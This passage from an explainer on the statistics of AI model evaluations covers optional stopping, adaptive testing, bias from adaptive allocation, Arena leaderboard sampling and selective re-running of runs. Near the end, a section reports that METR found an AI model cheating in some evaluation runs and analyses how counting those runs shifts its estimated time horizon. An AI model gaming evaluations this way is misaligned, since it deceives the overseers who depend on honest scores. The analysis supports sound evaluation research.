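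Much of the saving came from the original plan including more attempts than necessary. Pilditch took the same number of attempts as the shortened tests used, in 100 random orders, and calculated plain averages. On average over the orders, these came within 1.7 points of the full-run score for pass/fail benchmarks and within 0.3 points for continuous scores. An evaluator who had planned the shorter tests from the start would therefore have done about as well, but would not have known in advance how many attempts each test needed. Optstop determines that number during the run.

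### What the optstop experiments leave untested

All nine evaluations used the same design, so the savings may not carry over to evaluations with other designs. In a smaller trial with 100 items and five repeats on each of three benchmarks, optstop removed 59.5% of the attempts with δ = 0.05 and 92.2% with δ = 0.2.

The experiments also provide little evidence about stopping at the item level. Four of the nine evaluations would have ended after a single attempt on each item reached. On a pass/fail item, the interval is still about 25 points wide after ten successes in ten attempts, and narrowing it to below 5 points would take nearly 60 straight successes. If Pilditch used δ = 0.05 for items as well, the outcomes on a pass/fail item never determined how many times the model attempted it.

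Item-level stopping could cause a bias that these experiments would not detect. Pilditch's comparisons give every item's average score equal weight, which works only if those averages are unbiased. With more repeats or a wider δ, items with consistent results would stop early, which exaggerates high and low success rates, as an earlier section showed. If most items have success rates well above 50%, the equal-weight average will be too high.

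The group-level posterior avoids this problem if its prior is reasonable, because it uses each item's counts and can be computed without accounting for the stopping rule. Evaluators who stop repeats item by item should therefore report the posterior mean instead of the average of the item scores. Pilditch notes that the argument for ignoring the stopping rule does not strictly cover the item-level intervals, since their prior depends on the data. He expects this prior to have negligible influence by the time repeats of an item stop.

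In a simulation of the group-level model, nominal 94% intervals contained the true mean only about 80% of the time. Early stopping can't be the cause, because every simulated item had exactly ten attempts. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited samples, differences between items, and the model's indirect estimation of the population mean.

The last of these could explain nearly all of it. The model's interval is for the mean over the items tested, but the simulation compared it with the mean of the population that the items came from. With the simulation's settings, the choice of items adds exactly as much variance as the ten attempts per item. An interval that accounts only for variance from the attempts would contain the population mean about 82% of the time. For true rates between 10% and 90%, it would be 7.1 points wide on average, close to the published average of 7.0. The intervals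 may therefore be sound for a fixed list of items but too narrow for claims about other similar items.

The same weakness could matter when testing ends before the model has attempted every item. Pilditch checked this by replaying each of the six evaluations with pass/fail or continuous scores in 15 random orders. In all 90 replays, the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run score. This is reassuring for those benchmarks, although the full-run score is an estimate too and includes the attempts from the shortened run.

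When successes are rare, a short run of failures can produce a narrow interval near zero. To account for this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ if the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the multiplier, testing stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued to 910 attempts and the estimate was 0.8%.

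In that simulation, however, the multiplier applied whenever the estimate was below 10%. The package's default threshold is 1%, so with the default settings the multiplier might not have prevented the early stop at an estimate of 2.7%. The nine main evaluations don't show whether this is a problem, since none had a success rate below about 5%. Evaluators looking for rare misbehaviour can raise the threshold or require a minimum number of attempts.

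### Computerised adaptive testing

Some licensing exams for nurses and doctors stop at a chosen precision and also choose each question in the light of the earlier answers. This is called computerised adaptive testing. It relies on a model of how ability and difficulty determine the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp[−α(θ − β)]).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. (This α and β are not the error rates in Wald's test.) After each answer, the system updates its estimate of θ and selects the unused question that will give the most information about θ. It stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

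Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried this with 2,815 Chinese medical exam questions. Results from more than 40,000 medical students had established the difficulty of each question. They first simulated 3,600 test-takers under several stopping rules. The adaptive test needed 58 questions on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, compared with 89 when questions were chosen at random. The students' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1 on the same scale.

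The average error in θ was only −0.0014 with all 2,815 questions, and even closer to zero when testing stopped at a standard error of 0.316. But this average can hide larger errors. The system's prior pulls every estimate towards zero, so it tends to overestimate low abilities and underestimate high ones. These errors cancel in the average because the simulated abilities were spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5.

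The root-mean-square error, in which positive and negative errors can't cancel, differs more between the stopping rules. It was 0.10 with all the questions, 0.40 with a fixed length of 50 adaptive questions, and 0.72 when testing stopped at a standard error of 0.5. A stopping rule can therefore have almost no bias and still give poor estimates for individual test-takers.

Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 language models, stopping each test when the standard error fell to 0.3. The adaptive tests used 37 questions on average, and their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set. The average error was −0.033, compared with −0.130 for tests of the same lengths with randomly chosen questions. Positive and negative errors again partly cancelled in the average. The estimate for OpenAI's o1 rose from 2.25 to 2.42, while the one for Google's MedGemma-27B fell from 0.70 to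 0.45.

They also report that the adaptive tests ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full set. This is surprising because many neighbouring models differed in ability by less than 0.05. With a standard error of 0.3, chance should have reversed many of these pairs, so the result needs independent confirmation.

The number of questions depended strongly on ability. Testing o1 took 73 questions, while testing each of several models near the students' average took 23 or 24, because the set has few questions hard enough to measure the strongest models precisely. Pooling the answers across models would therefore give the strongest models about three times as much weight as those near the average.

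The share of correct answers in an adaptive test is also a poor measure of a single model, because each model receives different questions. Qwen2.5-3B answered 62.5% of its 24 adaptive questions correctly, but only 46.1% of the full set. The two ability estimates were much closer, at −0.24 and −0.18, because they account for each question's difficulty.

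## What if evaluators choose which models get more attempts, or which attempts count?

A computerised adaptive test uses a model's earlier answers to choose the next question. Evaluators can also use earlier results to choose which model or prompt gets the next attempt, or to decide whether an attempt counts. These choices can bias the ordinary success rate even if the evaluators fixed the total number of attempts in advance.

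### Sending more attempts to the units that do well

Suppose evaluators have three attempts to divide between models A and B, which both have p = 0.5. They make one attempt on each model and give the third to the one that did better, or to A if they tied. The table shows how this affects A's success rate.

| First attempts | Chance | Third attempt goes to | A's average final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
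| A succeeds | 50% | A | 75% |
| A and B both fail | 25% | A | 25% |
| A fails and B succeeds | 25% | B | 0% |

A's observed rate averages 0.5 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%. The error comes from the last row, where A fails once and the evaluators don't give it a second attempt, so its observed rate stays at 0%. If they had given it a second attempt, its rate would have averaged 25% in that row and 50% overall.

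The example follows Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, who give the bias for any two success probabilities. For A it is

bias = −½ · p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B.

The last row has probability (1 − p_A)p_B, and the missing attempt would have raised A's rate by p_A/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

Nie and colleagues prove that when the total number of attempts is fixed, using earlier results to choose which unit gets the next attempt never makes a unit's observed rate too high on average, provided the rule for choosing meets two conditions. A better record must never make a unit less likely to get the next attempt. And if the rule passes over a unit, that unit's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. Under such a rule, a unit's observed rate is too low on average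 whenever its number of attempts depends on its own results.

The bias is largest when a few bad results can greatly reduce the number of later attempts a unit receives. In simulations, a unit far behind the leader could have a smaller bias than one in closer competition, because it would have received few further attempts anyway.

Safety testers often do the opposite and give more attempts to the models that have resisted so far. If the third attempt in the example goes to the model with the lower observed rate, each model's observed rate averages 56.25%, which is too high. Both errors follow from the covariance formula in the section on stopping rules. The observed rate is too low on average if records with more attempts tend to have higher rates, and too high if they tend to have lower rates.

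Shin and colleagues show that Wald's identity still holds for each unit under steering. In the original example, A averages 0.875 successes and 1.75 attempts per run, a ratio of exactly 50%. An evaluator who repeated the whole three-attempt procedure many times could therefore pool all of A's attempts and get the right answer, but this isn't possible with a single run.

### Reporting the best performer

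The result about steering applies to a unit chosen before the test. Shin and colleagues warn that it can mislead practitioners, who often want the success rate of whichever unit did best. Choosing a unit for its high rate biases that rate upwards, and this bias can outweigh the effect of steering.

Suppose two models both have a success probability of p = 0.5. Evaluators make 10 attempts on each and then 90 more on the leader, tossing a coin if they are tied. The leader's rate averages 58.8% after the first 10 attempts and 50.9% after all 100, which is slightly too high. The other model's rate stays at an average of 41.2%, so the final rates differ by almost 10 points on average even though the models are identical. Each model is equally likely to lead, so the final rate for either particular model averages 46.0%, which is too low.

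The upward bias in the winner's observed rate grows with the number of models compared. If evaluators make 100 attempts on each of ten models, all with p = 0.3, the highest observed rate averages about 37%. They can remove this bias by making new attempts on the winner and reporting only those.

A related error comes from choosing which point in a test to report, rather than which model. In what Shin and colleagues call rewinding, an evaluator finishes the test, looks back over the running success rate, and reports it at a favourable point. With three attempts at p = 0.5, the highest point of the running rate averages 68.8%. Stopping at the first success within three attempts gives a slightly lower average, 66.7%, because testers who stop can't know whether the rate would have risen later.

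### Weighting attempts by their probability

Evaluators can correct for steering if the choice of unit was partly random and they recorded the probabilities. Let e be the probability, given the results so far, that the next attempt goes to a particular unit. At each step, inverse-probability weighting gives that unit a score of Y/e if it got the attempt, where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a score of 0 if another unit got it. The estimate is the unit's average score over all T steps.

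At each step, the unit has probability e of getting the attempt, so its average score is

e × p/e + (1 − e) × 0 = p.

The average over all steps is therefore also p. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) explains that the ordinary rate S/N lacks this property because its denominator, N, depends on the results, whereas T is fixed.

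The method also works if p changes during the evaluation, for example because a developer updates the model. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) defines the target as the average outcome an option would have had over all T steps, so the estimate is right on average for the unit's mean success probability over the whole evaluation.

To apply this to the three-attempt example, suppose we give the better performer the third attempt with probability 90% and toss a coin after a tie. The estimate for A is the average of its first result and its score at the third step. If A fails and B succeeds, A has a 10% chance of getting the third attempt. A success would then score 1/0.1 = 10, and A's estimate would be (0 + 10)/2 = 5, or 500%. This is impossible as a success rate, but such rare values balance the many records in which A's estimate is 0%, and the average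 is exactly 50%.

Under the original rule, A had no chance of getting the third attempt in that case, and weighting can't correct for attempts that had no chance of happening. Stopping at the first success creates the same problem, because no attempt can follow a success. Only the first attempt is certain to happen, which is why the earlier unbiased estimator used only that attempt.

Small selection probabilities make the estimate erratic, even when none of them is zero. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two equally good options. Each step in the first half chooses between them with equal probability, and each step in the second half chooses whichever was ahead at halfway with 90% probability. If both options have a success rate of p = 0.1 and the second half has 500 steps, an option's estimate from that half has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points if it was ahead and 4.4 points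 if it was behind. Because an option's estimate is precise in some runs of the experiment and imprecise in others, an ordinary confidence interval can be unreliable even when the experiment is long.

The augmented version of the method can reduce the noise by predicting the unit's success rate, m, from its earlier attempts only. The unit scores m when another unit gets the attempt and m + (Y − m)/e when it gets the attempt itself. The average score is m + (p − m) = p for any m, so a bad prediction reduces precision but causes no bias. With e = 0.1 and an accurate prediction, the variance of a score falls from 8.19 to 0.90 if p = 0.9, but only from 0.99 to 0.90 if p = 0.1. The prediction helps little when successes are rare, as in most tests for rare misbehaviour.

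Hadad and colleagues also give less weight to steps at which the unit was unlikely to get the attempt. In one version, they multiply each augmented score by √e and divide the total by the sum of the √e values. A success at a step where the unit had a 10% chance of getting the attempt then counts about three times as much as one where the attempt was certain, instead of ten times. This weighting introduces a small bias, but in long experiments the bias disappears and the weighting makes ordinary confidence intervals valid.

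In simulations with three options and an algorithm that favoured the best one, the augmented estimator without the extra weights was unbiased but very imprecise. The reweighted versions performed well, although the plain success rate often had a smaller mean squared error, particularly when the options differed clearly. An evaluator who only wants an estimate close to the true rate may therefore do better with the slightly biased plain rate, while one who needs a valid confidence interval has more reason to use the weights.

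All these estimators require known probabilities, and the reweighted ones also require that the probabilities don't shrink too quickly. So the estimators don't work when an algorithm always picks the unit with the best score, or when testers follow their own judgment. For example, participants in Gray Swan's competitions chose their own targets, so there are no recorded probabilities for their attempts. The confidence sequences from the last section don't require these probabilities, but their intervals are often wider.

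### Repeating the most informative prompts

Some evaluators give more attempts to the prompts with the most uncertain results, rather than those with the highest success rates. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own beta distribution for p and updates it after each attempt. Its estimand is the number of prompts with a p above a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, not the mean success rate.

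After each attempt, their method calculates the probability that each prompt's p is below the threshold. If this probability is g, the prompt contributes g(1 − g) to the variance of the count. The method then gives the next attempt to the prompt where one more result should reduce this variance most. The table shows the expected reduction for three prompts, with a threshold of 0.5 and a uniform prior.

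| Record so far | Probability that p is below 0.5 | Expected reduction from one more attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 50% | 0.0625 |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 50% | 0.0187 |
| 5 successes, no failures | 1.6% | 0.0004 |

The method tries the untested prompt first, then returns to the one with mixed results, and rarely retries the one with consistent results. It stops returning to a prompt whose record is clearly below the threshold. Choosing attempts this way biases the plain success rates, so evaluators should report figures from the posterior instead.

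Kher and colleagues compared this rule with giving every prompt the same number of attempts. One test used 27 GAIA questions, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano answered with web search. Another used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, where a refusal by the older model GPT-4o mini counted as a success. They measured how much of the budget the adaptive rule saved in matching the accuracy that equal allocation reached with the full budget.

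| Threshold | Saving on GAIA | Saving on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 40% | did not reach the same accuracy |
| 0.95 | 67% | 0% |

At the GAIA threshold of 0.9, the adaptive rule needed about 243 attempts instead of 405. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 for their main analysis, and the rule had no advantage. The model refused most requests nearly every time, so almost every request needed many repeats to confirm a refusal rate above 95%. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the refusal rate is above 0.95, but only 13 to be as sure that it is above 0.8. With a lower threshold, the method can finish with most requests quickly and spend the remaining attempts on the few uncertain ones.

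The savings depend on which answer the error is measured against. Kher and colleagues drew all attempts from a stored pool, which held 20 per question for GAIA, and first measured error against the posterior from the whole pool. After an average of 10 attempts per question, equal allocation had 3.4 times the error of the adaptive rule. The ratio was only 1.11 when they instead measured error against the count of questions whose observed rate in the pool was above the threshold. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the adaptive rule sooner approaches the answer it would give after using the whole pool, but much weaker evidence that it sooner approaches the truth.

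Adaptive allocation also complicates comparisons between two models, because each model may receive its attempts on different prompts. Kher and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that are informative for both models together and testing both models on each one. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 attempts per model, this method identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for equal allocation. Allocating attempts separately for each model raised this to 92%, although the two models almost never received the same numbers of attempts per prompt. Matching the allocations makes a comparison easier to explain, but it was less accurate than separate allocation in this simulation.

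### How Chatbot Arena chose and weighted its comparisons

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers turned about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models into a ranking. Each unit is a pair of models, and each vote is an attempt.

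The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score ξ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The organisers did not show all pairs equally often, because votes on closely matched models are more useful for the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also propose a rule that chooses each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote is expected to shrink its confidence interval. If two pairs have equally variable votes, the rule is about 31 times as likely to choose one with 100 votes as one with 1,000.

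They correct the imbalance with inverse-probability weighting, dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair so that every pair counts equally in the scores. Their confidence intervals also require that each pair's probability stays above some positive minimum and approaches a fixed value over time.

The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation. Suppose users prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%. No set of scores fits all three rates. If every pair counts equally, B comes first, since it wins an average of 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins 57.5%. But if A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs and nobody corrects for it, their direct comparison counts most and A comes first, however many votes are collected.

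*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rankings in general. Its method combines the weights with votes predicted by a language model. These predictions play the same role as the prediction m in the augmented estimator, and human votes correct their errors on average. In simulations, the method reduced the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without making it less precise.

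Sargent and colleagues prove that unless the predictions are perfect, the platform must keep choosing pairs partly at random to get reliable estimates. More precision would be useful because the rankings can be very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### Private variants and unequal exposure

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how the Arena worked in practice. They combined data on about two million votes with samples of comparisons from the website. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than expected. The Arena's operators disputed the paper's criticisms.

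Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues say these rates were often inconsistent with both the organisers' published policy and the sampling rule Chiang and colleagues proposed. Unequal rates alone don't bias the scores if the organisers weight each vote by the correct probability, but the scores of rarely shown models are less precise.

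Frequent exposure also has an effect that no weighting can remove. Developers can collect the prompts that users send to their models and train on them, which may change the success rate itself. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such data can therefore help a great deal on Arena-style prompts, but the experiment did not measure how much any particular company gained from it.

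The study also found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. When a company picks the version with the highest score, that score overstates the version's performance on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. If 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, as in chess ratings, a lead of 17 points means winning 52.4% of comparisons. The margin of error was about 21 points for each score, so the gap is no larger than we would expect from chance. The test shows that luck can move a model several places, but two copies are too few to measure the average advantage.

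We can estimate that advantage from the margins. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Picking the best of several identical copies would then inflate the score on average by about 6 points with two copies, about 20 points with 20 copies and about 22 points with 27 copies.

The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest much larger gains, but the paper describes them inconsistently. A summary gives an increase of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. If the scores were as precise as the Aya scores, chance alone would not produce either increase. Most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, or from scores based on far fewer votes.

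If one variant really is better at satisfying Arena users, its advantage will persist after release. Publishing it is unfair to competitors who could test only one version, but its score can still be accurate. The part of the gain due to luck disappears if the published score uses only votes cast after the developer chose the variant. If the score also includes the earlier votes, and there are as many later votes as earlier ones, about half of the gain from luck remains.

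A second experiment used two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that Cohere considered strong candidates. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues present this as a realistic estimate of the benefit, but one pair isn't enough to tell how much of the 38-point gap was luck.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the Arena publish every score, limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time, and return to the sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a developer had chosen from and adjust for the bias in the highest score, but it would not remove that bias.

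### Discarding runs in which a model cheated

Evaluators sometimes have to decide how to count a run after seeing it. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had to do this in June 2026 because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some runs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

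| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The range can be this wide because the horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate crosses 50%. If the success rate falls by only 5 percentage points each time the task length doubles, raising all the success rates by 15 points lengthens the horizon by about three doublings, or a factor of about eight.

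Discarding runs that involve cheating requires an assumption about how often the model would have succeeded in them without cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Discarding the 20 runs gives 50/80, or 62.5%, which is the right estimate of its honest success rate if it would have succeeded in 62.5% of those runs without cheating. If it cheated mainly when it could not solve the task, the true figure is closer to 50%.

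Discarding attempts also changes how many remain for each task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds honestly nine times. In ten attempts at a hard task, it cheats eight times, succeeds honestly once and fails once. If cheating counts as failure, its success rates are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. If the evaluators discard the eight cheating attempts, the equal-weight average is 70% and the pooled rate is 10/12, or 83.3%. Only two attempts at the hard task remain, so pooling gives the easy task five times as much weight. If the model had cheated in all ten attempts at the hard task, discarding them would have removed that task from the results.

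Counting cheating as failure avoids this problem if the evaluators want to know how often the model completes a task without cheating under the test conditions. It doesn't show how often the model could have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. To find that out, the evaluators would have to close the loophole and retest the model on all the tasks, including those where it hadn't cheated. If they retested only the tasks where it had cheated, the choice of tasks would again depend on the earlier results.

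### Adding attempts and re-running failures

Extra attempts can also change a score after the planned test has ended. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems (2.9%) within the fixed budget and reportedly 5 (7.4%) across all attempts. Both figures can be correct, but only the first is comparable with another model's result under the same budget. To interpret the second, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model had.

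Re-running only the failed tasks has a predictable effect on a score. If a model has p = 0.5 on every task, it passes 50% on the first run. If the evaluators repeat the failures once and replace each failure with the new result, the expected score is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

This is the rate of success within two attempts, mislabeled as a one-shot rate. Averaging the two results on each repeated task instead of replacing the first gives 62.5%, which is still too high. Replacing failures raises the rate less when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average rises from 50% to 59%.

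Evaluators may have a good reason to repeat a run, such as a crashed server. Suppose crashes affect 10% of runs at random and count as failures, so that a model with p = 0.5 scores 45%. Repeating only the crashed runs until they finish gives the correct 50%. But if evaluators can't tell crashes from genuine failures and repeat every failure once, the expected score is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or 69.8%. To avoid this, they can decide before the test which technical errors justify a repeat, and check successful runs for the same errors.

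Checking only the failures for scoring mistakes causes a similar bias. Suppose a model truly succeeds on 60% of tasks, and an automatic judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of successes and 5% of failures. The recorded score is 59%. If people review all the recorded failures and correct the mistakes, the score rises to 62%, because they restore the successes that the judge missed but leave the failures that it wrongly passed. The score was one percentage point too low and is now two points too high, even though every correction was right. Reviewing the recorded successes as well brings the score to 60%.

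A developer who repeats an entire benchmark and publishes the best run makes the same kind of selection. The differences that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs are large enough for this choice alone to decide a close comparison. Averaging all the runs avoids the bias and gives a more precise estimate than any single run.
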